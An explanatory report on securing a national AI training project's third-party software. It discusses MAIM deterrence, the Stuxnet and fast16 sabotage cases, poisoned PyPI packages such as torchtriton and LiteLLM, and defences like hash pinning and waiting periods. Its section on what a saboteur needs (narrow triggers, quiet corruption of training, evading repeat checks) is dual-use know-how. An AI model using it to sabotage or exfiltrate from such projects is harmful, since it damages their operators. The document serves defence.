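# Third-party software as a limit on securing a national AI project

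## The software an AI training project runs but does not own

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network. Its developer trains it by running one numerical procedure over an enormous body of data, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers called the model's weights. The developer's researchers write the code that describes the network and the procedure, but this is a small part of the software running in the data centre. The rest comes from chip makers, server makers and open-source projects (which publish their source code for anyone to read and reuse). Private AI companies build on this shared software today, and a government's national AI project would almost certainly start from it too. A rival state could then attack the project directly or through any outside supplier whose code the project installs.

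A *dependency* is code written by someone else that a program needs before anyone can build or run it. Dependencies have their own dependencies, called *transitive* dependencies, which usually make up most of the total, so an engineer who asks for one package may receive dozens. Whoever writes and releases a piece of code is *upstream* of everyone who uses it. The *training stack* is all the software between the AI chips and the researchers' own code. A *software supply-chain attack* reaches its target through code or tools that the target takes from someone else. Official usage of "supply chain" covers more than software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that the US National Security Agency and six other foreign agencies co-sealed, also includes training data, ready-made models, hardware and outside services.

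### From firmware to research code

The lowest layer is *firmware*, the software inside a device that runs below the operating system. An AI server has firmware in the chip that starts the main processor, in its network cards and disks, and in its GPUs, the graphics processors that have become the standard AI chips. Firmware also runs the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even with the main processor off. The operating system runs above the firmware and is nearly always Linux. Its central part, the kernel, controls memory and devices. The GPU driver plugs into the kernel and lets programs use the GPUs. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, comes with libraries of ready-made routines, including cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for common neural-network operations,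 and NCCL for moving data between GPUs.

Compilers translate source code into instructions that chips can run. They are installed on the training machines as well as the machines where engineers build software, because PyTorch can compile parts of a model during training. PyTorch is the framework in which most researchers write their models. It turns a short description of a network into calls to CUDA's libraries and calculates the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. The project also uses hundreds of Python packages for tasks such as loading data, recording results and reading configuration files. Engineers download these from a *package index*, a server such as PyPI. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton. The project's own code runs on top of all this software.

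| Layer | Who writes it | Source code | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device firmware and BMC | Server and component makers, often on a base from firmware firms such as AMI | Mostly closed; OpenBMC is an open alternative | A few times a year, irregularly |
| Operating system (Linux) | Thousands of developers, many on company payrolls | Open | New kernel every nine or ten weeks, fixes most weeks |
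| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Kernel part open since 2022, the rest closed | Several times a year |
| CUDA and its libraries | NVIDIA | Mostly closed; NCCL is open | Several times a year |
| Compilers | The GCC, LLVM and Triton projects; NVIDIA | Open, apart from some of NVIDIA's | One or two major versions a year for GCC and LLVM, with fixes between |
| PyTorch | Meta and other companies, under a foundation | Open | A release every two or three months, edits daily |
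| Python packages | Companies, academics, lone volunteers | Mostly open | Any day, on no common schedule |
| The project's own code | Its researchers and engineers | Closed to outsiders | Many times a day |

Roughly speaking, the code that is easiest to read changes fastest. A Python package is open and may change overnight. A BMC's firmware may stay the same for half a year, but outsiders can usually study only its machine code. Linux is an exception because it is open and changes quickly, yet controls the whole machine. Code high in the stack can also do harm. A Python package normally runs in the same process as the researchers' own code, with the same access to the weights in memory. Even a forgotten logging tool is therefore part of the project's *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system that must all work correctly for its security to hold. The trusted computing base of an ordinary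 training machine includes nearly everything on it.

### Theft, sabotage and deterrence

A rival with code inside this stack could steal the model's weights or sabotage its training. Theft gives the rival a copy of the model and leaves the project running, but it requires getting a very large file out of the data centre. Sabotage may disrupt training, so that runs crash or chips sit idle, or corrupt it quietly, so that the run finishes but the model is worse than it should be. Letting almost no data out of the data centre does a lot to prevent theft but much less to prevent sabotage, because malicious code already inside can work without communicating with its author.

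Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that saw a rival nearing decisive AI superiority would sabotage the rival's project rather than accept domination or the risk that the rival loses control of its AI. Because every state can foresee this, none should attempt to gain such superiority. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. Their ladder of measures runs from espionage up to missile strikes and wider war, and the covert measures are the ones that concern software. Attackers could, for instance, corrupt weights and gradients or disrupt the software that handles faulty GPUs. Training runs are non-deterministic and hard to predict even without bugs, so engineers could easily attribute a disappointing model to innocent causes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put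 weight theft on the same rung as covert sabotage, which makes sense if what matters is the gap between states, since sabotage slows the leader and theft helps a rival catch up.

MAIM is more credible if third-party code gives saboteurs a dependable way in, and less credible if a state can easily close it. Whether a state should try is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues think heavy fortification is unwise. They compare it to anti-ballistic missile defences, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Their estimates, though, are for physical facilities: burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long as usual. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply the argument to security more broadly. They argue that closing all the present weaknesses in the near term would take much time and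 effort and make the project much less competitive, and that some kinds of hardening could look like a drastic escalation. They also argue that a state that fortified its project while refusing talks and transparency would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the premise of MAIM. They argue that MAIM attacks are so far theoretical, that a state can rebuild a wrecked data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that an attacker who isn't confident of success makes a weak threat. They sketch an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hides the state of its programme, and hardens it so that sabotage looks futile. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM.

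Neither Wildeford and Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja estimate what securing the software dependencies would cost. Wildeford and Delaney's reasons for expecting failure apply better to a bombed building than to slowly corrupted software, since a project cannot repair what it does not know is broken. The charge of escalation also seems weaker for software than for bunkers, because satellites cannot see an engineer reviewing a package, and banks do much the same. The charge would be stronger for a sealed facility with its own software stack.

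### Stuxnet and fast16

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the best-known case of states sabotaging a rival's strategic programme through its software. The United States and Israel built this malware to damage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Industrial controllers from the German firm Siemens ran the plant's centrifuges, which spin at great speed to separate uranium isotopes. Engineers program such controllers from ordinary Windows computers that run the vendor's engineering software.

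The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant exploited software that the plant ran but did not own. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two versions of the attack. The earlier one needed someone to install it by hand or to open an infected configuration file in the Siemens software. A Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026). The later version copied itself over local networks and USB sticks, and contractors with laxer security than the plant's carried it inside. Siemens had shipped nothing malicious, and the attackers did not need bugs in the controllers. They used legitimate product features, which, as Langner observes, no vendor patches overnight.

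The earlier version took over the system that kept the plant running when individual centrifuges failed. When a very specific combination of process conditions occurred, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop while it shut valves and let the gas pressure rise. The later version attacked the motors. About once a month, it sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed. Any display of rotor speed would have stayed at the normal speed because the code that updated it had stopped running. In Langner's reading, both versions were meant to shorten the rotors' lives without destroying them all at once, so that Iranian engineers would blame their own machines.

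Nobody outside Iran knows how much time the country lost to this, and estimates range from a two-year setback to a net gain. Langner estimates two years, but he also calls the real outcome unclear and allows that the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had other causes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain, and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. A later report from their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the attack slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium, as quoted in the Iran Times. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed,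 according to Physics Today's summary of her study, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013).

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published research on a sabotage tool that may be a closer analogy for AI than Stuxnet, because it targeted computation. The tool's core components date from 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), a driver altered certain engineering programs as Windows read them from disk, so that they returned wrong numbers. SentinelOne could only suggest which programs were targeted, but a month later Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which are commercial packages that simulate crashes and explosions. The main tampering began only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, once the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding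 bomb. The code then gradually scaled down the pressure values.

The tool is real, and two firms' analyses agree on what it did. The identity of the victim is a strong inference. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Washington institute, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. How the engineers interpreted their false results is unknown. SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet is doubtful. Zero Day calls the two contemporaneous, since Stuxnet's makers registered domains for its control servers in November 2005 and ran a sabotage test early in 2006.

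The vendors of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, like Siemens, had shipped sound products. An audit of their source code would have found nothing, because the alteration happened on the victim's machines. SentinelOne notes that repeating the calculation on a separate, clean computer would have exposed the tampering. But fast16 spread through the local network, so other computers on it were likely to give the same wrong answer.

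### What a saboteur needs from a dependency

Both operations relied on five things that a saboteur working through an AI project's dependency also needs. One is *reach*, which means getting the code onto the target machines. At Natanz this took a mole or a contractor's laptop. A project that installs upstream updates brings the code in itself, so third-party software helps a saboteur more with reach than with the other four.

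The saboteur next needs a *trigger* that keeps the malicious code dormant everywhere except in the target, because a popular package runs on a vast number of machines, including many in the saboteur's own country. Stuxnet and fast16 recognised their targets by physical quantities that hardly anyone else would produce, and choosing those quantities took detailed intelligence. The code must also have an *effect* on something that matters to the project. A matrix library is an obvious place to put it, but any package that shares a process with the training code could also work.

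An AI saboteur can test an attack more easily than Stuxnet's makers could. Langner infers that they must have tried Stuxnet on a working cascade of centrifuges with real uranium hexafluoride, because the manipulations behave differently in empty machines. The saboteur can buy the same GPUs as the project and download the same PyTorch. The project's private code and settings are harder to get, and they matter a lot to whether an attack works. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and Langner thinks that this alone would have made the earlier version of Stuxnet useless.

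Sabotage is less certain to stay hidden than the MAIM argument about unpredictable training runs suggests, because engineers watch a large run closely and can repeat a suspicious stretch on other machines. But the repeat will not reveal the sabotage if those machines all use the same compromised library, just as it would not have revealed fast16.

The last of the five, a *lasting result*, looks the hardest to get, judging by attacks so far. A crash sets training back only a little, because training programs save copies of the weights at intervals and engineers restart from the last good one. Quiet corruption does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, since the later copies are damaged too. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) reviewed three decades of cyber operations, including Stuxnet, and found that the effects were often temporary and reversible. They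 forecast that AI will change this by letting attacks come faster than victims can recover.

### Three defences and two clocks

A defender can stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions. It can *inspect* the code, by reading or testing it, to look for the trigger or the effect. It can *isolate* the project, so that outside code enters only through a controlled gate and has little access once inside. Or it can *replace* the code with its own, which ends its reliance on upstream suppliers but leaves new developers to vet and new bugs to find. Isolation has to cover what comes in as well as what goes out. When Iran's national telecommunications provider cut Stuxnet off from its control servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer steer it, but the malware kept running.

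Each defence takes time. The work has to go faster than the code changes, and it has to be finished before the project becomes worth attacking.

Suppose the stack contains *S* lines of code, upstream developers change *c* lines a month, and reviewers read *r* lines a month. If every changed line counts as new work, the backlog shrinks by *r* − *c* lines each month, and the review catches up after *S* / (*r* − *c*) months. If *r* is no larger than *c*, it never catches up. With invented figures of 20 million lines in the stack, a million reviewed each month and 600,000 changed, the review takes 50 months. Freezing the code reduces *c* to zero and the review to 20 months, but the frozen stack keeps every flaw that upstream developers have since fixed in public, where attackers can look it up. These estimates are also optimistic, because a reviewer can read a malicious line and miss it.

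Change also makes work harder for saboteurs, as Iran's altered cascades suggest, but it won't stop a determined one. Symantec found that fast16 was fitted to as many as ten builds of its target programs, and that one older version seems to have been added after a newer one. The most likely explanation is that the engineers, puzzled by their results, went back to earlier software and the attackers adapted fast16 to it. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that the order of the additions may mean the attackers learned whenever their victims switched versions. The research organisation RAND has this class of opponent in mind for Security Level 5 (SL5), its term for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations.

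Hendrycks and Khoja name an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, as one threshold at which a project becomes worth attacking. A rival would have to be in position well before then. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the first version of Stuxnet was at work by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module of about 3,000 centrifuges, and preparations had begun two years earlier. By that precedent, a national project would need to check its dependencies while it is still assembling its machines, years before anyone could call it a bid for dominance.

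## Poisoned Python packages, and what private mirrors and sealed builds stop

By default, Python's installer fetches the newest version of every package an engineer requests. If an attacker gets a malicious version onto the package index for an hour, every machine that fetches the newest version in that hour gets it. This happened to a component of PyTorch in 2022, and three more times in 2026 to packages that AI developers use. All four malicious packages stole passwords and keys. There is no sign that any of them tampered with training, but a saboteur could reach a project the same way.

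### The false torchtriton package

Besides its stable releases, PyTorch publishes a *nightly build*, a daily snapshot for people who want new features early. In late 2022 the nightly build for Linux depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's packaged copy of the Triton compiler. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own package index, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI, the public index.

Engineers installed the nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer. They pointed pip at PyTorch's index and normally left PyPI enabled too, because many other dependencies came from there. Around 25 December someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, so pip now found that name on both indexes. In its incident report, PyTorch (2022) said pip installed the PyPI copy because PyPI takes precedence. More precisely, pip pools the candidates from all its indexes and usually installs the one with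 the highest version number, so an outsider can get a package installed by giving it a high enough number.

This is called *dependency confusion*. The security researcher Alex Birsan had already described it in early 2021, after using it to run his own harmless packages inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

The fake torchtriton included an extra program that ran when a user's code imported Triton. It collected the computer's name, the username, the network settings, the list of accounts, and the environment variables, which often hold passwords and access tokens. It also took the user's SSH keys, which open other computers remotely, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It sent all this out through encrypted queries to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The program skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it would not have taken a frontier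 model's weights, which are millions of times larger, but a stolen SSH key may open the server where the weights are.

Only people who had used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December were exposed, not users of the stable releases. On those machines, the program stayed idle until some code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The culprit may have been a careless researcher. One user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* quoted a notice from the false package's page saying the package was meant to find dependency confusion vulnerabilities. Another participant advised against believing the notice, and such a test does not require anyone's SSH keys.

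PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. It withdrew every nightly package that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. It also asked PyPI to delete the false package and hand over the old name. Such placeholders are the common remedy, according to the forum thread, and NVIDIA uses them for its CUDA packages. Each protects only one name, so an organisation with 200 private packages needs 200 placeholders, or an installer that cannot reach PyPI.

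### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

The attackers of 2026 published under the name of a real package, LiteLLM, so they did not need an unclaimed one. LiteLLM is open source and lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface. Training runs do not need it, but researchers who evaluate models or build AI agents may well use it, and it is also installed automatically with other AI packages that depend on it.

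The March attack came through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's release process used to search software for known flaws. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three causes: LiteLLM did not fix which version of Trivy to use, ran it in the same environment as the step that published releases, and stored long-lived publishing credentials there. The tampered Trivy read the credentials, and on 24 March the attackers used them to upload two bad versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so the packages no longer matched it. A post on Mozilla.ai's blog, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, treats that mismatch as the sign to watch for.

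The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), with about half of that time passing before anyone reported the problem. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages itself. It counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so somewhere between 40 and 50% of installs were taking the newest version automatically. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one automated system can fetch a package many times. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its builders had fixed the version of every dependency. People who had installed from the source code were also unaffected.

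After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its release process, began signing its container images, and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, which replaces permanent passwords with short-lived ones that only the project's release process can obtain. On 21 October, attackers took over that release process.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for AI coding agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) admit in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff noticed quickly and overwrote the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there needed to propose code changes on GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code, so somebody had given them an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker took that token and used it to steal tokens from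 two engineers with maintainer rights.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attackers overrode the protections on the release process and pointed it at a look-alike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The bad version reached PyPI at about 11:39. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, after it had been available for about an hour and three quarters. The matching container images stayed up until 14:20, so they were available for a little over two and a half hours.

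A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week because it was publishing fixes more often than usual, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers held two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

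LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature, or the fuller signed record known as provenance, can prove which pipeline made a file, but not whether attackers were running that pipeline.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework, and what changed after 2022

Four weeks later attackers hit Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, which gets nearly 200,000 downloads a month. They published one bad version at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and another at 21:08, and both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30. Each installed a small file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used Agent Framework. The code gathered credentials, mostly for Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and requested new ones from Azure, so changing the stored passwords afterwards was not enough.

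Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got permission to publish. Read (2026), writing for the security company Wiz in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, found signs that they had bypassed Microsoft's release process. The public repository had no release matching the first bad version's number, its main branch did not contain the malicious code, and the package lacked the source archive and matching core package that accompany every genuine release. The damage was probably small. The stolen data went to a free account on a public web service, and Wiz confirmed that the account captured at most 50 transmissions. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), Microsoft confirmed on 25 November that both versions were unauthorised and that its other Python packages were clean. It had closed the project's repository as a precaution and gave no date for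 reopening it.

Most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages with misleading names, as torchtriton did. PyPI's report puts the LiteLLM attack in a different class, in which attackers inject code into packages that are already popular. These attacks can spread because the malware steals developers' credentials, some of which allow the attackers to publish further packages. The March campaign went from Trivy to packages on npm (the JavaScript index), then to tools from the security company Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM, and on 27 March to telnyx, another Python package, where the malware stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In May a separate campaign poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, one of them the official package of the French AI company Mistral. In June, Microsoft confirmed an incident in which attackers had put credential-stealing code into 73 of its open-source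 projects, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

Discovery has become much faster. The torchtriton attack lasted about five days, while the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Agent Framework each lasted less than three hours. One reason is that security companies now examine new releases of popular packages almost as they appear. *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists eight companies that had published findings on Agent Framework by the day after the attack. PyPI also lets trusted reporters trigger an automatic quarantine.

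The quick discovery of these attacks is less reassuring when the threat is sabotage by a state. The malware ran on any machine it reached and sent secrets over the internet, which scanners look for. Code with a trigger as narrow as Stuxnet's doesn't need to do either. Nobody can tell from the attacks that were caught how long a quieter one would go undetected.

### How each defence works

*Pinning* means writing down the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones, and preferably a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a second file that matches a good modern hash. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it differs from the one on the list. A list with only names and version numbers keeps out new releases but would not detect a different file under the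 same name and number, which is why PyPI insists that a proper lock file include hashes.

A matching hash proves that a file is the same one an engineer recorded earlier. If that file was bad, pinning ensures that every machine gets it. Pinning also has to cover the tools used to build and check the software. For example, LiteLLM ran an unpinned scanner, separate from its own code, that exposed the project's credentials.

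A *private mirror* is an organisation's own copy of the packages it uses, which its machines install from instead of PyPI. It stops dependency confusion only if it replaces PyPI in the installer's settings. If engineers add it as an extra index alongside PyPI, they recreate the setup that let in the false torchtriton.

Mirrors also differ in how packages get onto them. The simplest kind fetches a package from PyPI the first time anyone asks for it and keeps the copy. An engineer who asked such a mirror for the newest LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October would have received the malicious version. The mirror might also have kept serving it after 13:23, because a quarantine on PyPI does not by itself delete copies elsewhere. A stricter mirror holds only packages that a reviewer has approved. This is better, but the protection depends on what the reviewer checks. A reviewer who checked only that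 each file was identical to PyPI's would have approved all four of these packages.

Comparing the package with the project's public source code is a more useful check. It would have exposed the March and November releases, whose malicious code was absent from the source. The comparison takes some work, since a package often contains compiled or generated files that are not in the repository. It also would not catch malicious code that is in the source.

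*Vendoring* goes further by copying a dependency's source code into the project's own code base and building from there. Updates appear as lists of changed lines, which engineers can review as they would a colleague's work. Building from source also protected LiteLLM users who installed from the public source in March. In October the attackers built their version from the look-alike repository, so the genuine source would probably have been clean, although they could have altered it with the owner's token. Vendoring suits small Python packages. It is much harder for PyTorch, because its code base is huge and changes fast, and impossible for the closed parts of CUDA. Whoever vendors a package must also merge every later fix.

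A *waiting period* makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. uv, a popular alternative to pip, has had such a setting for some time, and pip added one in 2026. The delay gives other people time to find a problem before the project installs the release. If everybody waited, PyPI might get fewer reports from users. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users in March, some of whom may have noticed the problem because they had installed it. But security companies would still find some problems, because they scan new releases whether or not their customers have installed them. In October, the first report came 27 minutes after publication.

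A *hermetic build* has no network access while it runs and can use only inputs declared in advance, with fixed hashes. In an ordinary build, an installation script may download something undeclared. A hermetic build fails if a script tries this. Malware that runs during a hermetic build can collect credentials but cannot send them anywhere. However, if the poisoned package is a declared input, the build accepts it, and the malware runs as usual once the finished software is on a machine with a network connection. Even without a connection, malicious code can alter the program during the build.

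The defences work best when a project doesn't change its dependencies. If such a project had already pinned them by hash, none of the four attacks would have reached it. The table shows what each package would have done to a project with each defence.

| Attack | Hash pins made earlier | Mirror that copies on request | Building from vendored source | Seven-day wait | Hermetic build alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
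| torchtriton, December 2022 | Stopped | Stopped only if the mirror preferred PyTorch's index | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped; the malware ran later, on import |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No theft during the build, theft possible afterwards |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stopped | Not stopped | Probably stopped; attackers could have altered the source | Stopped | No theft during the build, theft possible afterwards |
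| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No theft during the build, theft possible afterwards |

The column of earlier pins makes pinning look somewhat more effective than it is. A project has to update sooner or later, and an engineer who renewed the LiteLLM pin at noon on 21 October would have recorded the hash of the malicious file. Pinning only fixes the version, so the project needs another way to decide when it is safe to update. For these four attacks, a waiting period would have been enough.

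### A seven-day wait in numbers

A waiting period keeps out a bad release if someone discovers it before the period ends. A one-day wait would have kept out all three of the 2026 attacks in the table, but not torchtriton. A three-day wait, as in PyPI's example settings, would have let torchtriton through from about 28 December, two days before PyTorch heard of it. A seven-day wait would have kept out all four.

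A seven-day wait would not have blocked the backdoor planted in the compression tool xz Utils in 2024, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. A project could have installed it on the eighth day and run it for about four weeks. To keep it out, the project would have had to wait more than five weeks before installing any release, including those that fix known flaws.

Delaying updates leaves publicly known flaws open on the project's machines. If upstream developers publish *f* fixes a week for serious flaws in the stack, and the project waits *w* weeks before installing them, then on average *f* × *w* of these flaws are open at any time. If *f* is two, an invented figure, a one-week wait leaves two flaws open and a five-week wait leaves ten.

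AI has made each of those days more dangerous. Anyone can now give a model the old and new versions of a program and ask which flaw the change repairs. LiteLLM (2026) therefore assumes that attacks begin when a fix appears, rather than when the developers publish a description of the flaw, as they used to. When it repaired a critical flaw on 6 October, it gave the fix to its paying customers through a private index and didn't publish it until the 27th. This was a week later than planned, because LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every affected customer had heard of the fix and installed it. For three weeks its release engineers spent most of their time preparing fixes for older versions, since each had to be built, tested and published twice. This was the push for more frequent releases that led LiteLLM to relax its approval rule in the week of the attack, which helped to create another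 security hole.

The usual compromise is to let security fixes skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose updates automatically, do this by default. This works as long as someone checks that each fix is genuine, because an attacker who controls a project's accounts can also announce a fake one.

A national AI project can wait longer than most companies before installing updates, perhaps months, if its training cluster accepts no connections from outside. Old flaws are less dangerous on such a cluster because hardly anyone can reach them. The flaw that LiteLLM repaired in October, for example, was useful only to someone who could reach the gateway over a network. The main exception is software that reads training data, which needs fixes quickly however well the building is sealed. Strangers create the web pages and images that a model learns from, and a malformed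 file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it.

### Iron Bank, a store that a state already runs

The US Defense Department has had a store of approved software, called Iron Bank, since about 2020. Platform One, a software office in the Air Force, runs it. Iron Bank holds *container images*, files that pack a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any server. An approval there is meant to count across the department, so that each unit does not have to repeat the assessment.

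A software company or government team that wants to add an image to Iron Bank submits a recipe for building it. The recipe starts from a base system that Iron Bank has already approved and lists the outside files it needs, with their hashes. Iron Bank's automated pipeline checks the hashes and builds the image without open access to the internet, which is close to a hermetic build. Scanners then look for known flaws, malware and insecure settings. The contributor must fix each finding or justify leaving it, and reviewers check the justifications. Once they approve, Iron Bank signs and publishes the image. It keeps scanning approved images because people discover new flaws in old software.

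Iron Bank has well over a thousand images, each of which may contain hundreds of packages. But PyPI alone gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so Iron Bank can cover only a selection. A researcher who needs a package missing from the approved image has to wait, go without, or install it from somewhere else. Installing it from PyPI adds an unreviewed package to an approved system.

Patches take time to arrive. Iron Bank's acceptance rules have allowed contributors roughly two weeks to deal with a critical flaw (twice the seven-day wait), about a month for a serious one, and far longer for minor ones. Reviewers depend on the upstream project to publish a fix and on the contributor to update the recipe, so an image falls behind if its contributor loses interest. Some flaws stay in approved images indefinitely because a reviewer accepted the argument that they were harmless there.

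Iron Bank's slow review protects its users from attacks that last a few hours, though the delay wasn't designed for that purpose. If a contributor had submitted the poisoned LiteLLM package on the morning of 24 March, PyPI would have quarantined it long before the reviewers finished.

The scanners would probably have helped little that morning. They mostly compare a program's components with lists of known flaws and malware, which wouldn't include a new backdoor. The reviewers don't read the source code line by line, and for many commercial programs they couldn't, because the recipe copies finished machine code from the vendor's own image. In those cases, Iron Bank's signature means that the vendor's file went through the process and has not changed since. If a foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor in that file, Iron Bank would have distributed it across the department with a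 valid signature.

An AI project that built a similar store would have to choose how often to update it. Each quarter it could admit one new PyTorch release and a matching set of Python packages, all old enough for the short-lived attacks to have been discovered. Reviewers would have that quarter to examine the set before anyone installed it. Researchers would work with tools up to several months old, which is a real but bearable handicap in a race.

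## Software bills of materials: the American attempt to know what the state runs

Reviewers can check only the packages they know about. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, ideally including the transitive dependencies. In 2021 the US government set out to learn what was in the software its agencies ran, and to make suppliers vouch for how they had developed it. In January 2026 it dropped the government-wide requirement that suppliers vouch for their development practices. SBOMs have kept improving, and a national AI project could use them even if no law required it to.

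### SolarWinds, Log4j and the supplier's promise

In 2020 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. Their malware replaced one source file while the company's machines compiled Orion, so SolarWinds signed the backdoor and shipped it as a normal update. About 18,000 customers received it. The hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and nobody raised the alarm until December.

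President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 the following May. One of its provisions directed the Commerce Department to define what an SBOM must contain. The department's telecommunications office did so in July 2021, with seven required data fields, according to FOSSA, a company that sells SBOM tools.

Log4j is a free library that writes log messages for Java programs. In December 2021, its developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by getting a certain kind of text into its logs. The order came seven months before this disclosure, though Log4j is often given as a reason for it. A fix was available almost at once, but finding the copies was slow because Log4j was often a dependency of a dependency, packed inside some other product. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studied the episode, reported that one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours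 on its response.

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. Before using a supplier's software, an agency had to obtain a statement that the supplier followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting its build systems and tracking where components came from. A second memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the scope and deadlines. Suppliers vouched for themselves on a "Common Form" from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but did not have to.

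The form would have done little to secure an AI project. It exempted both open-source software that an agency downloaded itself and third-party components inside a commercial product. An agency could have installed PyTorch and all its dependencies without a statement from anyone.

OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides whether to keep using the form and whether to write contracts that require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects this to leave suppliers less certain of what the government wants.

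Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, replied that the form was not especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet its terms. SAFECode's main objection had been that the form covered too few practices. Lipner is probably right about large vendors, but this also limits what the form could achieve, since companies that were already careful could sign it without changing anything.

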